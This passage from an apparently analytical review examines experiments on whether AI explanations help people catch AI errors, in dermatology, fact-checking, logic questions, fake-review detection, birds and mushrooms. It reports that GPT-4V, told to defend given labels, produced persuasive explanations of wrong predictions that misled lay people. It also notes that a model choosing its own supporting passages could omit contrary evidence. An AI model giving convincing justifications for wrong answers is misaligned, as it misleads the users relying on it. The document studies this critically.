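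They lacked a dermatologist's sense of how irregular a harmless mole can be. Ford and Keane's participants had the same difficulty with Kannada numerals. GPT-4V seldom invented signs. More often, it applied a real medical criterion to a feature that was unclear or only partly present. The criterion is easy to state in a sentence, but judging a borderline case usually takes experience with many moles.

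Participants also seem to have judged the explanations' quality poorly. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations raised accuracy by about 11 points more than poorly rated heat maps and about 9 points more than poorly rated sets of similar images. Zewe's MIT news article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. They were also more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had explained the prediction.

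Ignorance may not be the only reason. Xu and colleagues suggest that a short text is easier to absorb than a heat map or a set of photographs to compare, so people may have accepted it without using what they learned in the lesson. They also note that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made its tone unusually confident.

The lay experiment took place in spring 2024, so GPT-4V is also old by now. A newer model would probably describe moles more accurately, but if it were still told to defend a given label, it might also defend wrong labels better. Asking the model whether the label is correct would be a different test.

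### Physicians given the same kind of help

A second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians, who are not skin specialists. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. The AI was correct about 79% of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help raised the physicians' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | First diagnosis correct | One of three diagnoses correct |
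|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +25.8 | +45.0 |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Language-model explanation | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Language-model explanations, which had helped lay people most, helped physicians least. When the AI was right, the estimated gain in correct first diagnoses was 10.0 points smaller with a language-model explanation than with a confidence score alone. When the AI was wrong, physicians with the explanation did 2.8 points better. Neither difference was statistically significant. Zewe writes that clinicians performed best with only the prediction, but this is true only for first diagnoses, and the advantage over written explanations could be due to chance.

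Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation came with them. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise acts as a "cognitive firewall" against the AI's mistakes. In their account, a physician checks an explanation against what they already know, while a lay person uses it to form a view. This is almost the same as claiming that verification requires domain knowledge.

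The two experiments can't establish it, however, because physicians and lay people did different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers and were right 69.7% of the time without help. Physicians chose from hundreds of skin diseases, and their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has deferred to the AI, but their score stays the same.

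The physicians had little accuracy to lose. The lay people's loss of 21.1 points is about 30% of their unaided accuracy. If physicians gave up correct diagnoses at the same rate, wrong predictions would lower their accuracy by roughly 3.5 points. About half the physicians answered before seeing the AI, and each saw two or three wrong predictions, so they would have lost about seven correct diagnoses in the whole experiment, which could easily go unnoticed. The physicians may have resisted the AI's errors, but the results could have been the same if they were misled as easily as lay people.

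The physicians did not readily accept correct advice. Even with the AI, only about a third of their first diagnoses were right, and about 60% of their lists contained the right diagnosis. They would have reached 79% by copying the AI's answer every time. Whatever made them cautious about its errors also led them to miss many correct answers. Much the same happened to the tutors who judged praise with GPT-4's help.

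Written explanations may also have helped physicians judge their own accuracy. With them, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (*r* = 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (*r* = 0.08). A doctor who knows when they are likely to be wrong can refer the patient to a specialist. But the published significance level implies that the first correlation is based on only about 26 physicians.

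### Medical students on the same task

The better test of expertise compares the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if all of their correct final answers were on cases where the AI was also correct. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. It was 7.3 points lower among people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about skin disease.

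This supports the claim about domain knowledge, because the photographs and the AI were the same for both groups. The measure has a serious weakness, though. Someone who ignores the AI completely will still count as deferential if they happen to get all of its wrong cases wrong, which is likely on such a hard task. With an accuracy of 11.5% and an average of 2.5 wrong predictions per person, the chance of this is about

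(1 − 0.115)^2.5 = 0.74.

So about three quarters of physicians could meet the definition without following the AI. Students who knew less about skin disease would meet it even more often. Some of the gap between students and physicians may therefore reflect how many diagnoses they could make alone rather than how readily they followed the AI. Counting how often people adopted the AI's particular wrong diagnosis would separate these two effects.

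The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate in their first answers, at 65.8% compared with 72.5%, a difference of less than one photograph in 12. People counted as non-deferential only if they were right about at least one of the two photographs the AI got wrong, so some difference in first answers was almost guaranteed.

Careful reasoning, as well as medical knowledge, predicted whether participants deferred. In the same analysis of students and physicians, each extra point on a short test of careful reasoning predicted a drop of 4.4 percentage points in the share of deferential participants. The test used puzzles with tempting wrong answers, such as working out when a growing patch of mould covers half a loaf. Willingness to think twice may therefore matter about as much as training, as the experiments on effort would suggest.

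Xu and colleagues also say that language-model explanations in particular misled students more than physicians. But their formal comparison of the two groups combines all four kinds of help, so it shows which group deferred more to the AI, not whether knowledge changed the effect of the explanations.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, published in *Nature Communications*, reports another experiment, in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma using an AI's predictions, with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cancers and harmless moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. The gain was statistically significant, but 20 of the dermatologists did worse with explanations and 22 showed no change. The average gain also doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors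 or accepted more of its correct answers.

### How the results changed in publication

*Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), with the same numbers of lay people and physicians and the same main figures. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, reports a gain of about 13% for lay people when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

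According to the preprint's summary, people did worse on cases the AI got wrong when they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The published summary is more cautious, saying only that this order may lead to stronger anchoring. The evidence for physicians is weak. Among those with language-model explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first, but after statistical adjustment the difference was 12 points and not significant.

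Columbia DBMI nevertheless presents the order as a weakness in the physicians' resistance. It also quotes lead researcher Orson Xu as saying that for less experienced users "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

### Claims and logic questions

Persuasive explanations also mislead people outside medicine. For *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested 80 online workers on fact-checking. People who read a language model's explanations worked faster than people who read search results and were about as accurate overall, but they relied too heavily on wrong explanations. They did so less when the model generated arguments both that a claim was true and that it was false, but they still did not significantly outperform people who read search results.

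Explanations can work much better when the reader has everything needed to check them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave each of 80 people ten logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI, ChatGPT-5, answered six correctly. The table shows how often people chose its answer when it was right, how often they found the correct answer when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy.

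| Shown to participants | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by the language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were the only group to do better than the AI alone, which scored 60%. For moles and used cars, by contrast, explanations increased agreement with right advice but didn't help people reject wrong advice.

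The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, where they had increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. The language model's explanations may have set out the conditions in each question more clearly, so that a reader could use them to find the right answer even if the explanation's conclusion was wrong.

The same approach failed on visual puzzles, in which people choose the missing piece of a grid of patterns. In a study of 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. It stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw an explanation, either a language model's text or a heat map. Their confidence rose only after the explanation.

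In a second puzzle study, with 100 people, those who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .055).

Neither task requires subject knowledge, so differences in domain knowledge can't easily explain why written explanations worked on one and not the other. Perhaps readers can check an argument about a logic question against its text step by step, but find it harder to match a description of a visual pattern to the shapes. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, as do the results in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

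The logic questions contained all the facts that readers needed, so these results don't show that fluent explanations can replace domain knowledge. To check a prediction that a mole is harmless, readers would need to learn from another source which features indicate that.

The evidence is also thin. Each group had only 20 people, who saw a total of 80 wrong answers. The group given the language model's explanations corrected 38 of them, compared with 22 for the group given the answer alone. Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for correcting errors as for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a mistake. The advantage in accuracy was large and held against each of the other groups. In the puzzle study, the groups also saw predictions from different AI models, and some models' errors may have been easier to spot than others'.

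### Agreement that proves nothing

Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment shows that an AI can be persuasive even to people who know something about the subject. With written explanations, people became slightly more willing to accept advice (*c* fell from −0.39 to −0.49) but could still barely tell right advice from wrong (*d′* rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35).

Some participants saw another form of apparent support, the AI's separate conclusions about the photographs and the specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not these two conclusions agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the verdict was correct.

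People still followed the overall verdict more often when they saw that the photographs and the specifications agreed. Seeing that the two conflicted made no difference to their decisions.

Trusting agreement can be reasonable, because two sources that reach the same conclusion are often more reliable than one. The participants had no way to know that this didn't apply here, even if they knew about cars. They needed the AI's record on cars where its conclusions agreed and on cars where they did not. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling users what a conflict means for the AI's reliability.

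### Claims that people already knew about

One recent experiment seems to count directly against the need for domain knowledge. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdicts on factual claims. The experiment, which is the fact-checking study in the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, found no significant effect of how much people already knew about a claim. If users need knowledge to judge an AI's reasons, this prior knowledge should have made some difference.

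Each person assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. Depending on the group, it explained its verdict, explained its uncertainty or gave no explanation. Everyone could open the two documents the model had based its verdict on.

Average agreement with the AI did not differ between familiar and unfamiliar claims, but knowledge could still have substantially improved people's judgement. The researchers balanced the cases so that the AI's verdicts were right as often as wrong. Suppose people accept 60% of right verdicts and 50% of wrong ones on unfamiliar claims, and 70% and 40% on familiar ones. Average agreement is 55% in both cases, but people catch 60% of the errors on familiar claims and only 50% on unfamiliar ones.

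The answer options make the result even harder to interpret. In early trials, people had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore changed the options to using the AI's prediction or doing more research. Participants who knew that the AI was wrong and participants who had no idea both had to choose more research.

Participants also rarely reported full knowledge of a claim, so there was little real knowledge to measure. Someone who calls a claim familiar may have heard it only as a rumour, which wouldn't help them judge a verdict on it.

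The experiment is better evidence against the strict claim that users must know the subject before they see the prediction. Participants rated the documents as their most useful source of information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who had an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed. People who trusted the AI more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the documents.

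If the documents gave people the facts they lacked, prior familiarity would matter less, even though checking a verdict still required knowledge. An experiment could test this explanation by hiding the documents from half the participants and reporting separately how often people accept right and wrong verdicts. If the explanation is right, familiarity should help people catch errors mainly when they don't have the documents.

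## Can the knowledge a user lacks be supplied with the prediction?

If users miss errors because they lack domain knowledge, supplying that knowledge should help them catch more. Designers could offer a lesson before the task, expert notes beside the prediction, passages from reference works, or labelled photographs to compare. Each method supplies only part of what an expert knows, so users still need to provide the rest.

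### Expert knowledge for amateur lenders

*The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (Dikmen and Burns, 2022) reports the most direct test. Non-experts chose investments with an AI assistant's help in a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which people lend money to strangers through a website. Only some participants had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified.

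Participants who were given the experts' knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong, as expected if the domain knowledge claim is true. They also said they trusted it less, but they did not invest better overall. The result on wrong advice is stronger evidence than most comparisons of experts with novices, because the researchers decided who got the knowledge.

The participants may also have rejected more of the right advice, as the tutors did with GPT-4's verdicts. Their lower trust is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. If an AI is right 80% of the time, rejecting 12 percentage points more of its wrong advice adds 2.4 points to people's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but accepting 3 points less of its right advice cancels that gain. A lender can also know to turn down a bad loan without knowing which loan to make instead, and in a short simulation a few unlucky defaults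 can outweigh several good decisions.

A thesis by Dikmen, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment so similar that it may be the same one. Of its 60 participants, some saw the domain knowledge on a separate display, some saw it as part of the AI assistant, and the rest did not see it. Those with the knowledge again relied less on wrong advice but, unlike in the earlier account, they also did better at the task. The knowledge had only a limited effect on how they viewed the AI. If the groups were equal in size, each had only 20 people, so a small change in the analysis could determine whether a gain counts as statistically significant.

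Neither account shows that people used the knowledge to check the AI's reasons. Someone who has just learned what makes a borrower risky can assess the borrower directly and ignore the explanation. To distinguish these two uses of the knowledge, an experiment would have to vary the explanations as well as the knowledge. The lenders also had to apply general advice to particular borrowers. A lender can know that heavy debts are a bad sign without knowing whether a steady job makes up for them.

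### Lessons drawn from the model

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained participants before asking them to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fakes, which a simple model could do with 86% accuracy. One tutorial listed six guidelines from research papers, for example that fakes contain more superlatives and that genuine reviews say more about where things are. Another used ten practice reviews. Participants judged each one and then saw the true answer, the model's prediction and the ten words most important to that prediction, with words associated with fakes in red and those associated with genuine reviews in green.

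Each of the three experiments had 480 participants. In the first, participants judged 20 new reviews without help from the model, and those who had taken a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. All five versions of the tutorial led to better results than no tutorial, but the improvement was significant for only two. Carefully chosen practice reviews worked no better than random ones.

In the second experiment everyone took the same tutorial, and most then had help with each review. People who saw the red and green words were right about 70% of the time. Adding the model's prediction, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy brought no significant gain. Highlights in a single colour, which did not show whether a word pointed to a fake, made no significant difference. People in an earlier experiment had been about as accurate with hardly any training, so the tutorial may have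 added little once people had the model's help. The third experiment gives better evidence that training helps, because it compared trained and untrained people who saw the same kinds of highlights, and the trained people were more accurate with every kind.

Lai and colleagues were encouraged that 26 of the 320 people shown coloured highlights (8%) beat the model on the 20 reviews they each judged. Luck could account for that. Someone who is right 70% of the time will outscore a model that is right 86% of the time on about 7% of such short tests, if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

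A tutorial built from a model's own patterns does little to help people spot the model's mistakes. Someone who has learned that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review will see nothing wrong when the model labels a genuine review fake because it mentions Chicago. The practice reviews came with true answers, but the model happened to be right about all ten, so participants never saw it fail. In the second experiment, participants trusted the model's right predictions more than its wrong ones, but they had all taken the tutorial, so we can't tell whether the tutorial was the reason.

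The tutorials also didn't explain why the words mattered. In a preliminary study with 16 engineering students, all 12 who saw practice reviews were confused about this, and one said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason for those words". Seven of the 12 just memorised words or matched patterns. People need to know the reason for a rule to tell when it will fail. For instance, a guest at a New York hotel might mention Chicago as a specific comparison, and a user who knows only that "Chicago" is a sign of a fake review would wrongly suspect this one.

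### Passages from a trusted source

An explanation can also quote a document. Fok and Weld consider factual questions answered from trusted sources a rare case in which an extracted passage lets people verify an answer. If an AI gives the year two countries signed a treaty and quotes an encyclopedia sentence that states it, a reader can confirm the answer without having known it. Two of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table were of this kind: Feng and Boyd-Graber's experiment on quiz questions and González and colleagues' experiment on questions about Wikipedia.

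The reader still needs to know that the source is reliable and to see that the passage answers the question. For example, a sentence about the signing of a treaty doesn't show when the treaty came into force.

Predictions are harder to support in this way because no reference work lists the answer. In an invented example, an AI predicts spruce and fir at 2,300 metres, and beside the prediction the user sees a line from a forestry handbook that puts those trees mainly above 2,700 metres. This gives a newcomer the fact they lacked and a good reason to doubt the prediction. But the handbook describes forests in general, and a forester would know to ask whether this patch lies in a cold ravine, where the trees grow lower down.

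An AI that picks the passage to support its own prediction could leave out the handbook's line about elevation, so a search that doesn't use the AI's prediction would be safer.

### Showing only the reasons people care about

In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to fit explanations to what people already believe. People say which reasons they consider relevant in a small set of cases, and software then uses their answers to choose which parts of the model's reasoning to show for new cases. In one experiment, participants provided this input themselves, either by criticising the model's reasons or by giving their own. In another, a panel of people similar to them provided it.

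The selected explanations showed promise in reducing overreliance and improving decisions, but some of the benefits seem to have come from letting people give their own input. Similarly, answering before seeing the AI's advice helped people in some of the experiments on effort.

Selection can hide the evidence of a mistake. The bone-age model had learned to rely on a hospital's tag. Software that filtered by relevance would remove the tag as irrelevant, and the radiologist would lose the best sign that the model was unsound. To prevent this, the display would have to show that something was missing, for instance that the filter had removed almost all of the model's reasons. A relevance filter also wouldn't catch the village house with the inflated price, because floor area would pass as relevant.

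The method can pass on knowledge only if the panel has some. A panel of foresters could tell a newcomer that elevation deserves attention, but the newcomer would still have to know what a particular elevation implies about the trees.

### Asking an assistant

A chat assistant could in principle supply whatever knowledge a particular user lacks, because the user can ask for it. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested such an assistant with 42 people who predicted bike rentals from the weather, the season and the time of day. They deliberately trained the prediction model on too little data, so that it learned some implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong winds. All participants saw curves of how each feature affected the model's predictions. Some could also question an assistant built on an OpenAI language model,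 while the others had a fixed set of questions and answers.

Participants practised on 16 cases and saw how accurate the model's predictions and their own had been. They then predicted rentals for new cases without feedback or assistance and answered multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |
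| Correct answers about how the model behaves | 50% | 47% |
| Correct answers about where it goes wrong | 34% | 31% |

Guessing would have given 20% on the first set of questions and 17% on the second. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues do not expect a much larger sample to change this, but 42 people are too few to be sure. Going by their test statistic, the chat assistant could have lowered the average error by up to 10 rentals or raised it by up to 15.

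Both groups made smaller errors than the model, whose average error was 120.6. The comparison favored the participants, because half of the practice cases had been chosen for the model's poor predictions, and the later cases were comparable. The researchers had also told participants that the model was unreliable. Nobody worked without assistance, so the improvement may have come from the practice, the curves or what people already knew about cycling.

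The assistant's job was to explain the model, so people could see that the curve for wind was wrong only if they already knew that fewer people cycle in strong wind. The researchers picked bike rentals because most people know such things. An assistant for forest cover would also have to teach the user about trees. A newcomer might not think to ask whether 2,300 metres is low for spruce, and would struggle to judge the answer. Users had the same difficulty judging language-model explanations of moles. Kruschel and colleagues plan a larger study that varies the curves, the assistance and the feedback separately and includes a group with no assistance.

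### Photographs with matching details

Labelled photographs give users evidence about the subject itself, but in the bird experiments described earlier, similar photographs often led people to accept wrong answers. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tried to make the comparison more useful by showing people where to look.

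They asked 355 lay people to judge whether an AI had named the right species of bird. Everyone saw the AI's confidence and, before each judgement, six pictures of the species it had named. One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw up to five training photographs of that species that resembled the bird overall. Two more groups saw photographs the AI had chosen by comparing small patches of each image, with boxes around five pairs of matching patches, and the AI used a different matching method for each of these groups. The AI was right about half of the birds.

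| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Similar photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Matched patches, first method | 84.9% | 50.3% | 67.6% |
| Matched patches, second method | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

(The 96.3% and the 50.3% follow from other published figures.) The boxes themselves seem to have helped, because other groups who saw the same photographs without boxes were about 4 percentage points less accurate in their judgements.

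The matched patches look less helpful when the results are analyzed with signal detection theory. People who saw the second kind of matched patches were barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones than people without an explanation (*d′* of about 1.17 versus 1.05). The two groups differed more in how readily they accepted answers, with the matched-patch group more cautious (*c* of −0.50 versus −0.75). People who saw plain similar photographs had the highest *d′*, about 1.35, but they accepted answers so readily (*c* = −1.11) that they missed two thirds of the errors. These figures are rough because they pool everyone's answers and because each group judged different birds, mostly with a different AI.

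Reluctance to agree helps when half of the answers are wrong, but on the full set of test photographs, the AIs were right about 85% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that rate, they would judge 81% of the answers correctly with the second kind of matched patches, 83% with no explanation, and 87% with similar photographs. Accepting every answer would give 85%.

However, people may not need to judge every answer. Nguyen and colleagues also tested accepting the AI's confident answers and having people check only the doubtful ones. With this approach, the second kind of matched patches raised accuracy on birds by 0.8 points over the AI alone, while plain similar photographs lowered it by 0.7.

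In a parallel experiment with pictures of mostly familiar things, people did best with no explanation. They were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 77% to 79% for those who saw matched patches. If explanations worked only for people who already knew the subject, they should have helped with the familiar things and not with the birds. The results make more sense if the patches supplied something people needed for unfamiliar birds but not for familiar objects, although here too the groups saw different images.

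A box can highlight a difference between two wings, but only someone who knows the species can tell whether it distinguishes two species or just a young bird from an adult. The AI also doesn't always pick the patches a birder would, and some show background. When the researchers made it compare five standard body parts instead, such as the beak and tail, it became slightly less accurate.

### Picking mushrooms without knowing them

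*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the claim that users need domain knowledge. In the study, 410 people went on a virtual mushroom hunt with an app that classified photographs of mushrooms. They had to pick the edible mushrooms and leave the poisonous ones. Some players saw both attributions and examples as explanations. Separately, some received a lesson on how the AI worked.

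Players who saw explanations did better than those who did not, and their trust was better calibrated. Contrary to what Leichtmann and colleagues had expected, neither the lesson about AI nor players' knowledge of AI or, more surprisingly, of mushrooms had a detectable effect on performance.

Perhaps the examples supplied the knowledge the players lacked. Someone who has never seen a death cap can compare the mushroom in front of them with photographs of known species. Chen and colleagues' proof does not rule this out, because it does not cover examples with true labels. If so, the experiment contradicts the claim that users must already know the subject, but supports the idea that the knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the model.

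If this account is right, knowledge of mushrooms should still have helped the players who saw no explanations, since they had no photographs to make up for what they didn't know. An average over all players could hide this difference. Suppose the correlation between mushroom knowledge and performance was 0.2 among players without explanations and zero among players with them. Over the whole group it would be about 0.1, and a study of 410 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation that small. Showing that the two groups differed would be even harder. With about 205 people in each, their correlations would have to differ by roughly 0.28 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

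Less interesting explanations are also possible. If nearly all the players knew very little about mushrooms, those who knew slightly more would have had no real advantage. General knowledge may also be the wrong kind, since knowing what a chanterelle is doesn't help someone tell two brown woodland species apart. And if the app was usually right, explanations could have raised scores just by making players follow it more often, as explanations did in many other experiments. The improvement in calibrated trust counts against this last possibility, though it does not show how many wrong classifications players rejected.

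Mushroom picking also differs from most of the other tasks in that a doubtful user has a safe option. A real forager loses very little by leaving a mushroom behind. Suppose that picking a poisonous mushroom is nine times as bad as leaving an edible one. The forager should then leave any mushroom with more than a 10% chance of being poisonous. If 5% of the mushrooms the app calls edible are poisonous, the forager should pick a mushroom it calls edible. But suppose the example photographs look like a poor match, which happens three times as often with poisonous mushrooms as with edible ones. The chance of poison rises to 14%, and the forager should leave the mushroom. They still have no idea which species it is, and the app is still probably right. Weak evidence that a novice can read may therefore be enough to improve decisions here, although it would be of little use to someone who has to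 name a bird.

Because players saw attributions and examples together, the experiment can't show which helped. Testing them separately would be the best way to find out whether the result threatens Chen and colleagues' theory. If attributions alone helped people who knew nothing about mushrooms to reject wrong classifications, labelled photographs could not be the reason, and the result would count against the theory. If only the examples helped, the players would have been learning about mushrooms from the app, which is consistent with the theory.

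Even with good examples, a forager needs to know which features to check. A death cap grows from a sac at the base of its stem, but the sac is often buried, so a photograph taken from above will not show it. A novice could compare the caps carefully and find a convincing match with an edible species without knowing to dig for the sac.
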